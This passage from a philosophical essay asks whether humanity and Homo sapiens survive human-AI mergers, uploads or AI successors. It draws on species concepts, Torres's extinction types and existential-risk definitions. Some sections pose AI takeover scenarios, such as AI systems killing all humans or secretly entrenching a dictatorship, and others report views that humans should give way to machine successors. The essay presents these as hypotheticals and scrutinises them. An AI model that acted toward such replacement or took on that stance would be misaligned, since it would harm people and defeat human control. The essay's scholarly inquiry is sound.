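| Same working brain | Survives | Dies, at no exact moment | Dies |
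| Pattern | Survives unless the pattern changes too much | Survives | Survives |

Theorists who base personal identity on psychological continuity disagree about whether a person survives uploading because they disagree about what must cause that continuity. Some require the same brain, while others accept any reliable cause, including a scanner. If the copies start running before the bodies die, each person will also coexist with their copy for a while, as BioDave does. Parfit would say that people might lose their identity through uploading and still keep what matters.

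Under animalism, a person may well survive having their brain replaced with an artificial one, much as they could survive getting a pacemaker, because the heart still beats and the cells still divide. An animalist who thinks the brainstem holds an organism together might disagree if surgeons replaced the brainstem too. If biological theories of consciousness are right, the animal could survive the operation but have no further experiences, and few people would want to survive in that way.

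The implant case is the safest for people already alive. The question of surviving the merger does not arise for later generations, because a child who has had an AI from the start has no earlier, unmerged self to lose.

### Why humanity can outlive everyone

Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and more than nine in ten of them are dead. Humanity has continued because people had children before they died. Even if Schneider is right and the first generation to merge dies in the process, humanity might continue through that generation's children.

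Personal survival doesn't guarantee humanity's survival either. In the replacement case, everyone alive might live for thousands of years, but without births a few accidents a year would slowly reduce their number. A civilisation could also last while its individual members did not. Moravec expected uploaded people to exchange memories and skills until most of what each one remembered had happened to somebody else, and he thought death and identity would "lose their present meaning". Knowledge would accumulate, but it might no longer make sense to ask whether any particular person had survived.

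Schneider told Horgan that after several hundred years of being herself, she might accept a radical enhancement even if she did not survive it. She imagined that her "descendant" could then live until the end of the universe. Parents can have similar hopes for a child, but having a child doesn't require them to die.

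## Whether the human species survives

Even knowing exactly who survived a merger would not always tell us whether *Homo sapiens* had ended, because biologists disagree about what a species is. They have proposed more than twenty definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*.

### When a species is extinct

Conservationists list a species as extinct when no reasonable doubt remains that its last member has died. The passenger pigeon is a rare case with an exact date. Hunters and loggers reduced it from billions of birds to one captive, Martha, who died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914. More often, biologists infer that a species is extinct after repeatedly searching the places where it used to live and finding none.

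A species is functionally extinct when a few members survive but can no longer renew the population. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can have children but cannot rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* would still exist then, though probably not for long. Conservationists also use "extinction" in several other senses (World Economic Forum, 2016). For example, a species is extinct in the wild if its only living members are in captivity. Bernal's "human zoo" would leave unmodified people in something like that condition.

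These judgements all assume that biologists can recognise a member of the species when they see one. With merged humans, that is the difficulty.

### Interbreeding, branching and descent

The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the best-known definition of a species, a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with outsiders. A man with a brain implant can have children with a woman without one, and the implant does not alter the genes their baby inherits, so both parents belong to the same species. Under this definition, implants would split humans into two species only if people with implants stopped having children with everyone else and eventually became unable to do so.

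Mayr's definition leaves out organisms that reproduce without sex, and it is hard to apply when barriers to interbreeding are partial. Neanderthals and the ancestors of living people had fertile children together, and people whose ancestry lies outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, yet many biologists class Neanderthals as a separate species. No one can test whether people living 300,000 years apart could interbreed, either.

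The German entomologist Willi Hennig wanted classification to follow the family tree of life, so he defined a species as the stretch of a branch between one split and the next. When a line divides, the old species ends and two new ones begin, even if one of them is identical to its parent. A line that never divides remains one species however much it changes. If a storm carries a few finches to an island and they become a separate species, then by Hennig's rule the finches on the mainland also belong to a new species, even though they have not changed.

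Michael Ghiselin, in 1974, and David Hull, in 1978, argued that a species is a historical individual, more like one enormous organism than a substance such as gold. An animal belongs to a species only if it is part of that species' line of descent, whereas any atom with the right structure is gold, wherever it is. In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a son's best friend may look just like him without being one of the family. Hull argued that natural selection can gradually make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on, so the generations of a species must be causally connected.

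On Hull's view, no trait makes anyone human. A child born without the capacity to reason is as human as any other, while aliens who happened to look and think exactly like people would not be human. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, so that nobody can make music or do science. She concludes that humanity would have ended, but the victims would still be *Homo sapiens*.

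Hull's account is less definite about when a species ends. A species that splits might end, like a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that divides in half and leaves no parent behind, or it might survive, like a hydra, which grows a bud and lives on beside its offspring after the bud drops off.

### Change along one line

A species can also end without its line dying out, by changing into a descendant species. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction, and early relatives of humans provide a disputed example. *Australopithecus anamensis* lived in East Africa from about 4.2 million years ago, and *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton Lucy, came later. In 2006 William Kimbel and colleagues compared fossils from four sites and found that the jaws and teeth changed step by step from the oldest site to the youngest. They inferred that *anamensis* had evolved into *afarensis*.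 If so, *anamensis* disappeared only in the sense that its descendants changed enough to need another name.

In 2019 Yohannes Haile-Selassie and colleagues described an *anamensis* skull 3.8 million years old. They compared it with a slightly older piece of forehead bone, which they assigned to *afarensis*, and concluded that the two species had overlapped for at least 100,000 years. If so, *afarensis* split off from one population of *anamensis*, and the others survived for a while and then died out without leaving descendants. The argument depends heavily on that one piece of forehead, so the earlier view may still be right.

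If everyone merged with machines and went on having children, the whole species would change as a single lineage. If only some people merged, and they had children only with one another, the species would split into two lineages.

Even if the human line never splits, taxonomists have to decide where the old species ends. Recently Extinct Species' *Defining Extinction* calls this boundary largely arbitrary, because it depends on how many identifying traits a population can lose before taxonomists rename it. Hennig's rule avoids the decision by ruling out pseudoextinction. Under that rule, people's descendants a million years from now would still be *Homo sapiens* if the line had never divided, whatever machinery they had inside them.

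### Whether a machine can belong to the human line

Hull's argument requires inheritance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "genetic or otherwise", but it does not require a biological body. A woman with an artificial heart or an artificial brain belongs to the human lineage because she was born into it. A machine that nobody gave birth to would have to join the lineage in some other way.

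An upload, a computer copy of a person's mind, is the best candidate for a machine that continues the human species. It resembles a particular person because it was copied from them, and technicians can copy it again. If uploads varied and some left more copies than others, natural selection could act on them. Copying passes on no living matter, but reproduction may not require that. When HIV reproduces, the infected cell makes new viruses from a DNA copy of the old virus's genes, and the new viruses need not contain any of the original's atoms.

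A bigger problem is that an upload of a woman would have her memories but, unless technicians added her genome, nothing from which to grow a human being. A daughter inherits none of her mother's memories, but she does inherit genes that can build a human body, and she can pass them on, mixed with someone else's. The upload might continue the woman's mind very well, but the mixing of genes that held the species together would have stopped.

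A brain scan in storage is only a record of a person, just as a dodo genome on a hard drive is only a record of a dodo. Sceptics might say the same of the upload, but a running upload could learn things the woman never knew and make plans of its own. Perhaps it is a product instead, like a beaver's dam, since engineers built the system that runs it. The AI in the successor case is clearly a product, because people made it. It resembles them because they trained it on their writing, but it is not a copy of anyone.

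Human engineers would make an upload by copying a person, and biologists have never had to classify such a thing. It is probably most reasonable to say that the upload descends from that person but doesn't belong to the same species. It could found a new line, as the first member of an asexual species might. Richard Boyd's rival account of species gives more weight to shared traits and the processes that maintain them. It leads to a similar answer, because an upload has no human body and did not develop as humans do.

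If a scan counts as inheritance, and everyone uploaded and their bodies died, the human line might have changed without permanently splitting. Under Hennig's rule, *Homo sapiens* would then still exist, on servers. Biologists could avoid this conclusion by insisting that the tree of life connects only living organisms, but that would be a decision about what the tree is for, which no experiment on the uploads could settle.

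Torres expects uploads to be so unlike biological humans that people would class them as "an entirely novel species". But difference alone does not make a new species, since a caterpillar belongs to the same species as the butterfly it becomes. Torres also predicts that uploads would share memories and personality traits until they melded into a hive mind. If that happened, biologists might find no separate lines of descent to classify.

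### Torres's kinds of human extinction

Species concepts help determine whether *Homo sapiens* has ended, but they do not describe what, if anything, comes afterwards. In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) distinguishes at least six kinds of extinction, some of which specify what follows.

| Kind | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Demographic | The human population has fallen to zero, perhaps only for a time |
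| Phyletic | *Homo sapiens* has evolved into another species |
| Terminal | *Homo sapiens* has disappeared entirely and for ever |
| Final | Terminal extinction has happened, and humans have left no successors |
| Normative | Humans have successors, but these lack something that successors ought to have |
| Premature | Humanity has ended too early, before achieving something it should have achieved |

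Phyletic extinction is another name for pseudoextinction. The difference between demographic and terminal extinction could matter because capable machines might keep frozen embryos and raise people from them after a few centuries without any humans. Torres has also used the terms differently. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal extinction" includes leaving no successors, which is final extinction in the table.

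A merger can cause terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, without causing final extinction, in which the species also leaves no successors. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) gives an example in which genetic engineers create a new species of posthumans within a generation or two. The posthumans do not age, and they may connect their brains to the internet. The remaining members of *Homo sapiens* eventually die out, but the extinction is not final because the posthumans are their successors.

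Torres defines a successor as anything that comes after humans. Taken literally, this is too broad, since ants would probably outlast people too. Torres evidently means beings that come from humans and take their place. Even this narrower definition includes an AI with badly chosen goals that killed everyone and then spent eternity making paperclips. Human extinction would not be final in that case, but it would be normative for anyone who thinks successors ought to do more than that.

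Consciousness is Torres's main example of what a successor might lack, and moral status is another. People who disagree about which qualities matter will therefore disagree about whether normative extinction has happened, even if they agree on all the facts. *La dictadura del futuro* (Mantella, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any loss of the properties that matter. It cites the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but loses its humanity. By Torres's definition, this would be normative extinction only if the film's humans were successors to people like us.

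*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Two mergers could lead to the same state by very different processes. In one, nearly everyone uploads gladly, and the few who refuse die childless of old age. In the other, the uploads' robots kill those who refuse. Someone who cares only about suffering and shortened lives would object to the second and might accept the first, while someone who wants the species to continue would object to both.

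### The five cases

The table applies the species concepts and Torres's kinds of extinction to the test cases, except for normative extinction, which depends on what the successors are like.

| Case | Interbreeding group | Hennig's branch | Historical individual | Kind of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Continues | Continues | Continues | None |
| Replacement | Ends with the last body | Ends with the last body | Ends with the last body | Final, if nothing succeeds it |
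| Upload | Ends | Ends, unless scanning is inheritance | Ends, unless scanning is inheritance | Terminal, not final |
| Split | Continues | May end | Continues | None |
| Successor | Ends | Ends | Ends | Terminal, not final |

In the implant case, people keep having children with one another, so *Homo sapiens* continues. Even if an evolutionary transition eventually bound each family to its AI, the human part would keep its own ancestry, as mitochondria still belong to the family tree of bacteria. After many thousands of years, taxonomists might decide that implanted people had changed enough to need a new species name, which would be phyletic extinction. But Finneron-Burns notes that scientists count every member of the genus *Homo* as human, so a new *Homo* species would be human too.

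The people in the replacement case have artificial brains in living human bodies, and they were all born into the species. *Homo sapiens* therefore still exists, but it has been going extinct since the last birth, even if the last death is 10,000 years away. The survivors could reverse this while their bodies still made eggs and sperm. If they never did, and nothing took their place, the extinction would be final. This is the only one of the five cases that could leave no successors, although it may let everyone alive survive for thousands of years.

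Torres's categories put the upload and successor cases under the same label, although only the uploads are copies of particular people. Torres did not intend the categories to measure how closely successors are related to the people they follow, so they cannot distinguish a merger that carries humans into the new population from one that replaces them.

The split case shows that a merger need not end *Homo sapiens*. If the merged minority still has children with unmodified people, the species has not divided. If the minority becomes a separate breeding line, it resembles the hydra's bud, and the parent species lives on. Only Hennig's rule, under which a species ends when it splits, gives a different result. Billions of unmodified people would then belong to a new species because a small group had left, but the extinction would only be a change in classification, since none of them would have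 died or changed.

### What could end the unmodified

Unmodified humans would survive the split, but they might not last indefinitely alongside merged people. Low birth rates alone would take a long time to eliminate them. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If the unmodified averaged 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and eight billion people would take some 40 generations, or 1,200 years, to dwindle to 10,000. Groups with large families would also make up a growing share of the population as it shrank. The Amish of North America, who avoid much modern technology, have about six children per family, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years.

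Losing children to the merged population could speed up the decline. If a share *c* of each generation converts, the unmodified population changes in each generation by a factor of

(children per woman ÷ 2.1) × (1 − *c*)

If three in ten converted, the remaining families would need an average of three children to keep their numbers steady. The Amish would do this easily, since more than four in five of their children stay. A group with small families and good schools might shrink if its graduates could find work only by merging.

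The human species could die out without anyone using force. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". But conversion threatens the species only if converts leave the breeding population, as a childless person would by uploading. A man who gets an implant and then has three ordinary children has not endangered *Homo sapiens*.

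The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that people should engineer their own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. Most enthusiasts for posthumans do not go that far. According to Torres in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, many are merely indifferent to what happens to *Homo sapiens* once posthumans exist, and some expect "legacy humans" to live on. Torres thinks this indifference would have much the same result in practice, because unmodified people would use up resources that posthumans believed they could put to better use.

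Torres compares the survivors' position to that of the white rhino, whose survival makes no difference to the human economy. The comparison is more hopeful than Torres intends. Hunters had reduced the southern white rhino to fewer than 100 animals by about 1900, but conservationists have since brought it back to more than 15,000. The northern white rhino, which matters just as little to the economy, is down to two females. Most people were indifferent to both subspecies, but the southern rhinos recovered because a few people with land and legal power protected them in time.

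A rich posthuman civilisation could probably easily spare enough farmland for a few million people. It would also have to leave them a breathable atmosphere, which is harder to set aside than land. The cyborgs James Lovelock imagined, for instance, might let the oxygen run down because they had no use for it, and no reserve on Earth could protect people from that for long.

Violence would have to be extremely thorough to end the species. A war that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, roughly as many as were alive 3,000 years ago. Human armies usually stop when the enemy surrenders, but an attacker that wanted to eliminate unmodified humans might continue, and it could use an engineered disease to reach people in remote places. Merged people who still had human bodies would have a reason for restraint, because they could catch the disease, but uploads would not.

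These pressures could also work together. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Researchers disagree about how much competition, interbreeding, small numbers and bad luck each contributed, and they have found no evidence of a campaign of extermination. Unmodified humans would begin with a far larger population, but they could likewise lose their best land and many of their children, until they were too few to survive a drought or an epidemic.

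### What biology leaves to a definition

Biologists would agree that *Homo sapiens* survives if unmodified people are still raising children, and that it is extinct if no human body remains and nobody can ever produce another. They could test whether merged people still interbreed with unmodified people and measure how far their genes have diverged. But they would have to choose a definition before saying how much change makes a new species, or whether a scan of a person can count as a parent.

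They could not make that choice by applying the rules for naming species. A species' name belongs to whichever population includes its type specimen, the individual that serves as its official reference. In 1959, the botanist William Stearn proposed that the type specimen for *Homo sapiens* should be Carl Linnaeus, who named the species. Taxonomists could be certain that Linnaeus belonged to *Homo sapiens* and still have no rule for deciding whether an upload of one of his descendants did.

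## Whether humanity survives in the sense used in existential risk research

Most people who study existential risk think it hardly matters whether an upload belongs to *Homo sapiens*. They study events that could permanently ruin the long-term future, and by "humanity" they usually mean whatever must survive for that future to go well. Their definitions tend to allow for beings without human bodies.

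### Four definitions

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In 2013 he defined it as a risk that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will die out too early, or that most of its potential to develop in desirable ways will be lost for good. The second part covers futures in which people survive in permanently bad conditions, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Bostrom wrote "intelligent life" instead of *Homo sapiens* because he saw no reason to think that the biological idea of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". He thought it might be very desirable for people to change themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, depending on what they became.

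The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He refers to humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but he includes any "new kinds of moral agents" that people give rise to. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, notes that this differs from Bostrom's wording. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, it would be Earth-originating intelligent life, but humanity would not have given rise to it. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The post therefore refers to humanity or its "descendants".

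Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a definition by testing simpler ones against cases. She starts with "the extinction of the human species". But the species will end eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only an early end could be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't be a concern in itself if people evolved until biologists counted them as a new species. She adds that, from an impartial point of view, AI, genetically enhanced posthumans or even a mutated competitor species could replace humans without catastrophe, if the replacements were also intelligent and sentient, meaning able to have experiences that are good or bad for them.

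The planet doesn't matter in itself either. If the Earth became uninhabitable while people flourished elsewhere, nothing of the relevant kind would have been lost. But an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the end of life from Earth. Greaves concludes that if existential catastrophe is a kind of extinction, it is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". If crows evolved great intelligence and took over from humans, the relevant kind of life would continue under this definition, but under Ord's, humanity would have ended unless people had produced the crows.

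Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, use the broadest definition. They count as human "any civilization that traces to the current human population", including one led by robots that people or their descendants engineered. This lets them discuss the next billion years without repeatedly asking whether the civilisation is still human. They also suggest, while admitting the idea is controversial, that technology might greatly improve life on Earth by replacing humanity with "something superior". Torres, now a prominent critic of such ideas, co-wrote the paper.

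### What a successor has to be like

An AI that reasoned well about ethics but felt nothing would meet some of these standards and fail others. It would be intelligent, and it could run a civilisation that traced back to humans. Ord would presumably include it if something without feelings can be a moral agent, which philosophers dispute. It would fail Greaves's standard because it is not sentient, though she adds in a footnote that such an AI could still prevent a catastrophe by creating many other beings with good lives.

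The table shows whether the right kind of being still exists in each of the five test cases.

| Case | Bostrom's intelligent life | Ord's humans and new moral agents | Intelligent, sentient life | Civilisation traced to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Replacement | Ends with the last death | Ends with the last death | Ends with the last death, or earlier if artificial brains are not conscious | Ends with the last death |
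| Upload | Continues | Continues if uploads are moral agents | Continues if uploads are conscious | Continues |
| Split | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Successor | Continues | Continues if the AI is a moral agent | Continues if the AI is conscious | Continues if the AI maintains a civilisation |

The upload and successor cases both end *Homo sapiens* on most biological definitions, but they may not end humanity in the sense used in existential risk research. The people in the replacement case could also avoid ending humanity in this sense by building successors before they died.

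Bostrom and Ord would also ask what had happened to humanity's potential. In the implant case, a government that controlled everyone's implants might permanently prevent people from changing how they lived. Every cell in that row would still read "continues", but the loss of potential could make this an existential catastrophe.

### How much value has to be lost

Greaves wants a definition that also covers permanent dictatorships and similar disasters, so she turns to the value of the future. Her preferred approach uses expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

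V₀ − V₁ > α × (V₀ − Vₓ)

V₀ is the expected value of the future before the event, V₁ is its expected value if the event happens, and Vₓ is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The threshold α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose that the future is worth 100 if people stay as they are, and nothing if humanity dies out. Everyone then uploads, with a 30% chance that uploads are conscious. If conscious uploads would have a future just as good as ours, and unconscious ones a worthless future, the expected value falls from 100 to 30. This 70% loss is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. If the chance of consciousness were 60%, the loss would be only 40%, and uploading would not count as a catastrophe at either threshold, even though there would be a 40% chance that nobody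 would ever experience anything again.

Greaves also considers a definition based on the value that is actually lost. By that standard, uploading would be a catastrophe if the uploads were unconscious and not otherwise, but nobody could be sure at the time. A later discovery that they felt nothing would only be evidence of a catastrophe that had already happened. To get this result from expected values, Greaves changes the probabilities according to what an event causes and ignores what it merely reveals. In her own example, AI has secretly made a dictatorship permanent, and the catastrophe is the takeover, not people's later discovery that they can't reverse it.

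Applying the formula still requires deciding what "humanity" means, because Vₓ depends on it. Suppose every human died and conscious AI then ran a future 99% as good as ours. If "humanity" means living humans, this event is the same as the benchmark, so V₁ equals Vₓ. The loss is then 100% of the benchmark, which makes it an existential catastrophe under the formula even though only 1% of the future's value is lost. To avoid this result, "humanity" in the benchmark has to include the AI. Greaves's earlier cases support that reading, but the arithmetic doesn't establish it.

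Futures that pass the same threshold can also differ greatly in value. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". Maxipok is Bostrom's principle that people who want to improve the long-term future should concentrate on avoiding such catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that the principle makes sense only if most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They argue that people can also influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. A merger that reduced the future's value by 45% would pass both of Greaves's thresholds but would be well worth preventing if a better one were available.

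### What AI safety researchers try to protect

Researchers who want to make AI safe need a goal they can work towards before philosophers agree on what counts as human survival. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine 29 areas of AI research for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction. They ask whether humanity should be considered extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations (uploads) carry on. They leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present safety work.

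They aim for the survival of the human species because it is relatively concrete and most people agree that it is important. The obvious alternative is AI that provably benefits all of humanity, but researchers would first have to decide what counts as a benefit, and people's preferences are often unclear, change over time and conflict.

This is a sensible choice for engineers, who don't need a theory of personal identity to stop an AI from poisoning the air. But the question Critch and Krueger leave open affects one of their main arguments. They think an AI that could transform the Earth and couldn't be stopped would probably make it uninhabitable unless people took great care, because humans need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures. Machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. If emulations counted as human, humanity could survive many more of the changes such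 an AI might make. An AI that let the oxygen run out but kept the servers going would be "misaligned" by Critch and Krueger's definition, which refers to the human species, but might be safe by a broader one.

Critch and Krueger also set aside extinction that people could have prevented at every stage but did not. The upload case would be of this kind if everyone freely chose to upload. Critch and Krueger concentrate on extinction that people cannot prevent, so a plan that met their safety goal might still allow the species to end by choice.

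*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often conflate. Biological survival means that members of *Homo sapiens* are alive. Civilisational capacity is the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable human civilisation. Human agency is people's practical ability to influence that civilisation's direction, including by challenging decisions and changing the arrangements that govern AI. The permanent loss of any one of these can be an existential catastrophe.

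The distinction is useful for assessing mergers because a merger could protect one of the three while damaging another. In the implant case, biological survival and civilisational capacity might be intact, with healthy people and working cities, but human agency would be lost if the implants' makers took every important decision. The case of a woman whose own AI made most of her decisions would be harder to judge. She has gained agency if the AI is part of her, because its influence is then hers, but she has lost agency if it is an outside adviser. Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer a test for telling these apart, and they acknowledge that their measure of agency has no calibrated scale.

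They also warn against multiplying the chances of preserving each one. When each has a 90% chance of lasting, the chance of keeping all three is about 73% if the risks are independent, 90% if the same failure would destroy all of them, and 70% if no two losses could happen together. A merger might link the risks very closely, because one faulty implant could damage people's health, work and judgement at once.

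Sienicki and Sienicki classify the end of *Homo sapiens* as existential because they assume it would also end the prospects they care about. They cite Baum and colleagues for the possibility that successors would preserve those prospects, and say that anyone who allows for this would have to define continuity and revise the classification. They don't define continuity themselves.

### Human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing

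Finneron-Burns tries to define humanity. She starts with the idea that it is simply all living humans, but finds that this leaves out too much. In one of her cases, the two remaining survivors cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. Humans are still alive in both cases, yet she thinks humanity is over. In a third case, "Hell on Earth", everyone leads a wretched life because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. She suspects that most people would deny that humanity had survived here too.

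These cases might suggest that humanity consists of abilities and achievements, whoever has them. Uploads or conscious AI could then continue humanity without any human beings, as Bostrom and Ord accept. Finneron-Burns rejects this and defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On her definition, humanity would end if machines replaced people, even if the machines could do everything that people can.

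To explain why bodies matter, she draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the music may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it matters to people because they feel kinship with their own kind.

Kinship is a poor reason for drawing the line at the body. A man whose mother has uploaded may feel far closer to her than to a stranger with an ordinary body on another continent. He could be mistaken about whether she is still his mother, but the feeling would be real, and Finneron-Burns's argument depends on what people feel. Feelings of kinship can also be too narrow. People have often refused to recognise other humans as their own kind, but those humans were still part of humanity.

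The definition also gives odd results when the body changes gradually. In the replacement case, people with wholly artificial brains still have human bodies, so they seem to meet it, while Bernal's brains in cylinders seem not to, though most people would probably think that the brain matters more than the rest of the body. Finneron-Burns could require a human brain as well as a body, but she would then have to say how much of the brain a person may replace. Any figure would be arbitrary, a problem that theories of personal identity also face.

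Her requirement of reason raises a different problem for the implant case. She mentions a variant of the virus in which people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. It is unclear whether people who could reason only with their implants switched on would meet her requirement. They could be like a person who needs glasses to read but can still read. They could also be like someone who has an assistant summarize every letter, and who has stopped reading even if the summaries are excellent. Which comparison fits would depend on whether they took part in the reasoning or only received its results.

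Flourishing is the most doubtful part of the definition. Suppose a dictatorship made everyone miserable for a century and then collapsed, and the survivors rebuilt their cities and were happy. If flourishing is necessary, humanity ended and then began again, although the same families lived through both periods. It is more natural to say that humanity survived in a terrible condition. Finneron-Burns recognises the alternative view that flourishing gives humanity its value but is not part of what humanity is. This view fits the dictatorship case much better, and it lets someone say that merged people are miserable without denying that they are human.

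### Knowledge of the past and relations between generations

Finneron-Burns takes one more case from the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines generations of humans that each start from scratch, without knowing that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Finneron-Burns suggests that the missing part is people's connection to past and future generations and to what they have done. Ord likewise treats humanity as something larger than its members, which cooperation made possible and which continues as individuals come and go.

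Merged people might have a closer connection to the past than anyone alive today. In the implant case, a girl could inherit an AI that could repeat its conversations with her great-grandmother. But if a state interfered with what families passed on, as Rainey fears, a whole generation could lose the memory of its real past while believing that it remembered everything. Frick's generations know nothing about their predecessors, so they at least have no false beliefs about them.

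Uploads would keep their memories of human life, perhaps for ten thousand years, but they might have no new generations. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die, and contrasts it with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can preserve without making another. A population of ageless uploads would be more like the Sphinx. It would keep its history, but nobody would grow up in it, learn from older people and then disagree with them. Uploads could restore much of this by creating new minds and bringing them up.

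An AI trained on human writing might know more history than any historian, but that would not be enough to make the history its own. A Japanese scholar of ancient Rome may know more about Cicero than most Romans did, but is not a Roman. To become one, an outsider had to join the Roman community and live in it. If people worked beside AI systems for two centuries and gradually entrusted them with hospitals, observatories and unresolved debates, the last humans could reasonably regard those systems as heirs. An AI that found the same knowledge in an archive after everyone had died would have a much weaker claim to be humanity's heir. The argument for AI successors, as stated, applies to both scenarios.

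Lavazza and Vilaça proposed in 2024 that humanoid robots could preserve human value after human extinction by learning to imitate people's most important characteristics. They admit that choosing those characteristics would be hard, and suggest leaving the choice to an algorithm. But people have always argued about which parts of their culture to keep, and those arguments are a large part of what connects one generation to the next. Robots would therefore be better heirs if they could continue arguing about what to keep, instead of only copying the results of past arguments.

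Shared history therefore comes in degrees and doesn't require a human body, so it is a better guide to mergers than Finneron-Burns's definition. But it may be too broad, because people who had murdered a family and moved into its house might know the family's history very well.

### When successors kill everyone

By the broad definitions, humanity might survive even if every human were killed. Suppose that conscious AI systems, trained on human culture, kill everyone painlessly one night and then flourish for a billion years. Intelligent, sentient life from Earth continues, and so does a civilisation that traces back to humans. Ord's requirement of moral agency may not exclude the AI systems either, because murderers are usually moral agents, able to understand the reasons against killing and act on them even though they didn't.

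Defenders of these definitions can reply that the killing would be wrong on other grounds, just as a massacre of a million people is wrong even though it is not an existential catastrophe. The reply is correct, but it shows that the definitions are an incomplete guide to action. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of that number, so they would barely change a calculation of the future's total value. The objection to the killing has to come from people's right to live, or from some other principle outside the calculation.

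Another reply is that the definitions are meant to identify events in which the future loses most of its value. Greaves defines existential catastrophe, and does not claim that humanity survives whenever no such catastrophe occurs. This is a good defence of her definition, but it works less well for Ord and for Baum and colleagues, because they extend the words "humanity" and "human civilization" to the successors.

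The choice of words matters outside philosophy because someone who hears that a company will protect humanity probably assumes that this includes their grandchildren. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records the argument that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, preserving something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ended. Such missions might well be worth doing, but they would not protect anyone's grandchildren.

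One could instead add a condition to the broad definitions, that successors continue humanity only if they did not kill the humans. This gives the desired answer but makes survival depend on how the change happened. A country disappears whether a neighbour conquers it or its citizens vote to join that neighbour, although only the conquest is a crime. For humans too, it seems clearer to judge separately whether they still exist, whether anyone wronged them and how good the following future is.

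### When everyone chooses to change

Narrow definitions have the opposite weakness. Over two thousand years, people might accept a series of small improvements. One generation eliminates cancer, another strengthens memory, and a later one begins to replace ageing tissue with artificial parts, until eventually nobody has a human body. Nobody is coerced or dies early, and parents go on raising children they love. If existential catastrophe means the extinction of the human species, this would be one, even though nobody could say when it happened and people may have lost nothing they wanted to keep.

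Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended, which is defensible. An ending need not be a disaster, and she allows that an extinction might not be lamentable. But she also holds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out. On that view, this contented civilisation would be no better than an empty planet. Many people who would be sad about the loss of human bodies would find that hard to accept.

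The best defence of a narrow definition is that consent and gradual change do little to guarantee a good outcome. People could approve of every step in a merger and still regret the result. Or they might be unable to regret it, since an implant that changed their values could make them pleased with it. The people Bostrom imagined outsourcing their mental functions could lose consciousness through a series of voluntary steps.

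A definition that requires sentience would count that outcome, but not the contented civilisation, as the end of humanity, so it fits the two cases better than a narrow one does. But nobody can yet test whether an artificial mind is conscious, so people would have to apply the definition before they knew which future they were creating. The narrow definition is therefore useful even to someone who thinks it mistaken, because a society that kept a large unmodified population would still have conscious members if everyone else turned out not to be conscious.

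## Whether it would matter if only merged or machine successors remained

Suppose the last unmodified human has died peacefully in old age, and the merged people or machines that remain are doing well. A definition of humanity can settle whether the word applies to them, but not whether anyone should regret the outcome. Some philosophers and AI researchers think nothing important would necessarily be lost. Others think something would be lost even if the successors were happier and wiser than any human.

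### Machines as children

Moravec thought people could move into machines, but he was also content for machines to take over even if they didn't carry any particular person's mind. In *Robot* (1999) he called them humanity's progeny, or "mind children". He thought people should give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute", preferably after a comfortable retirement.

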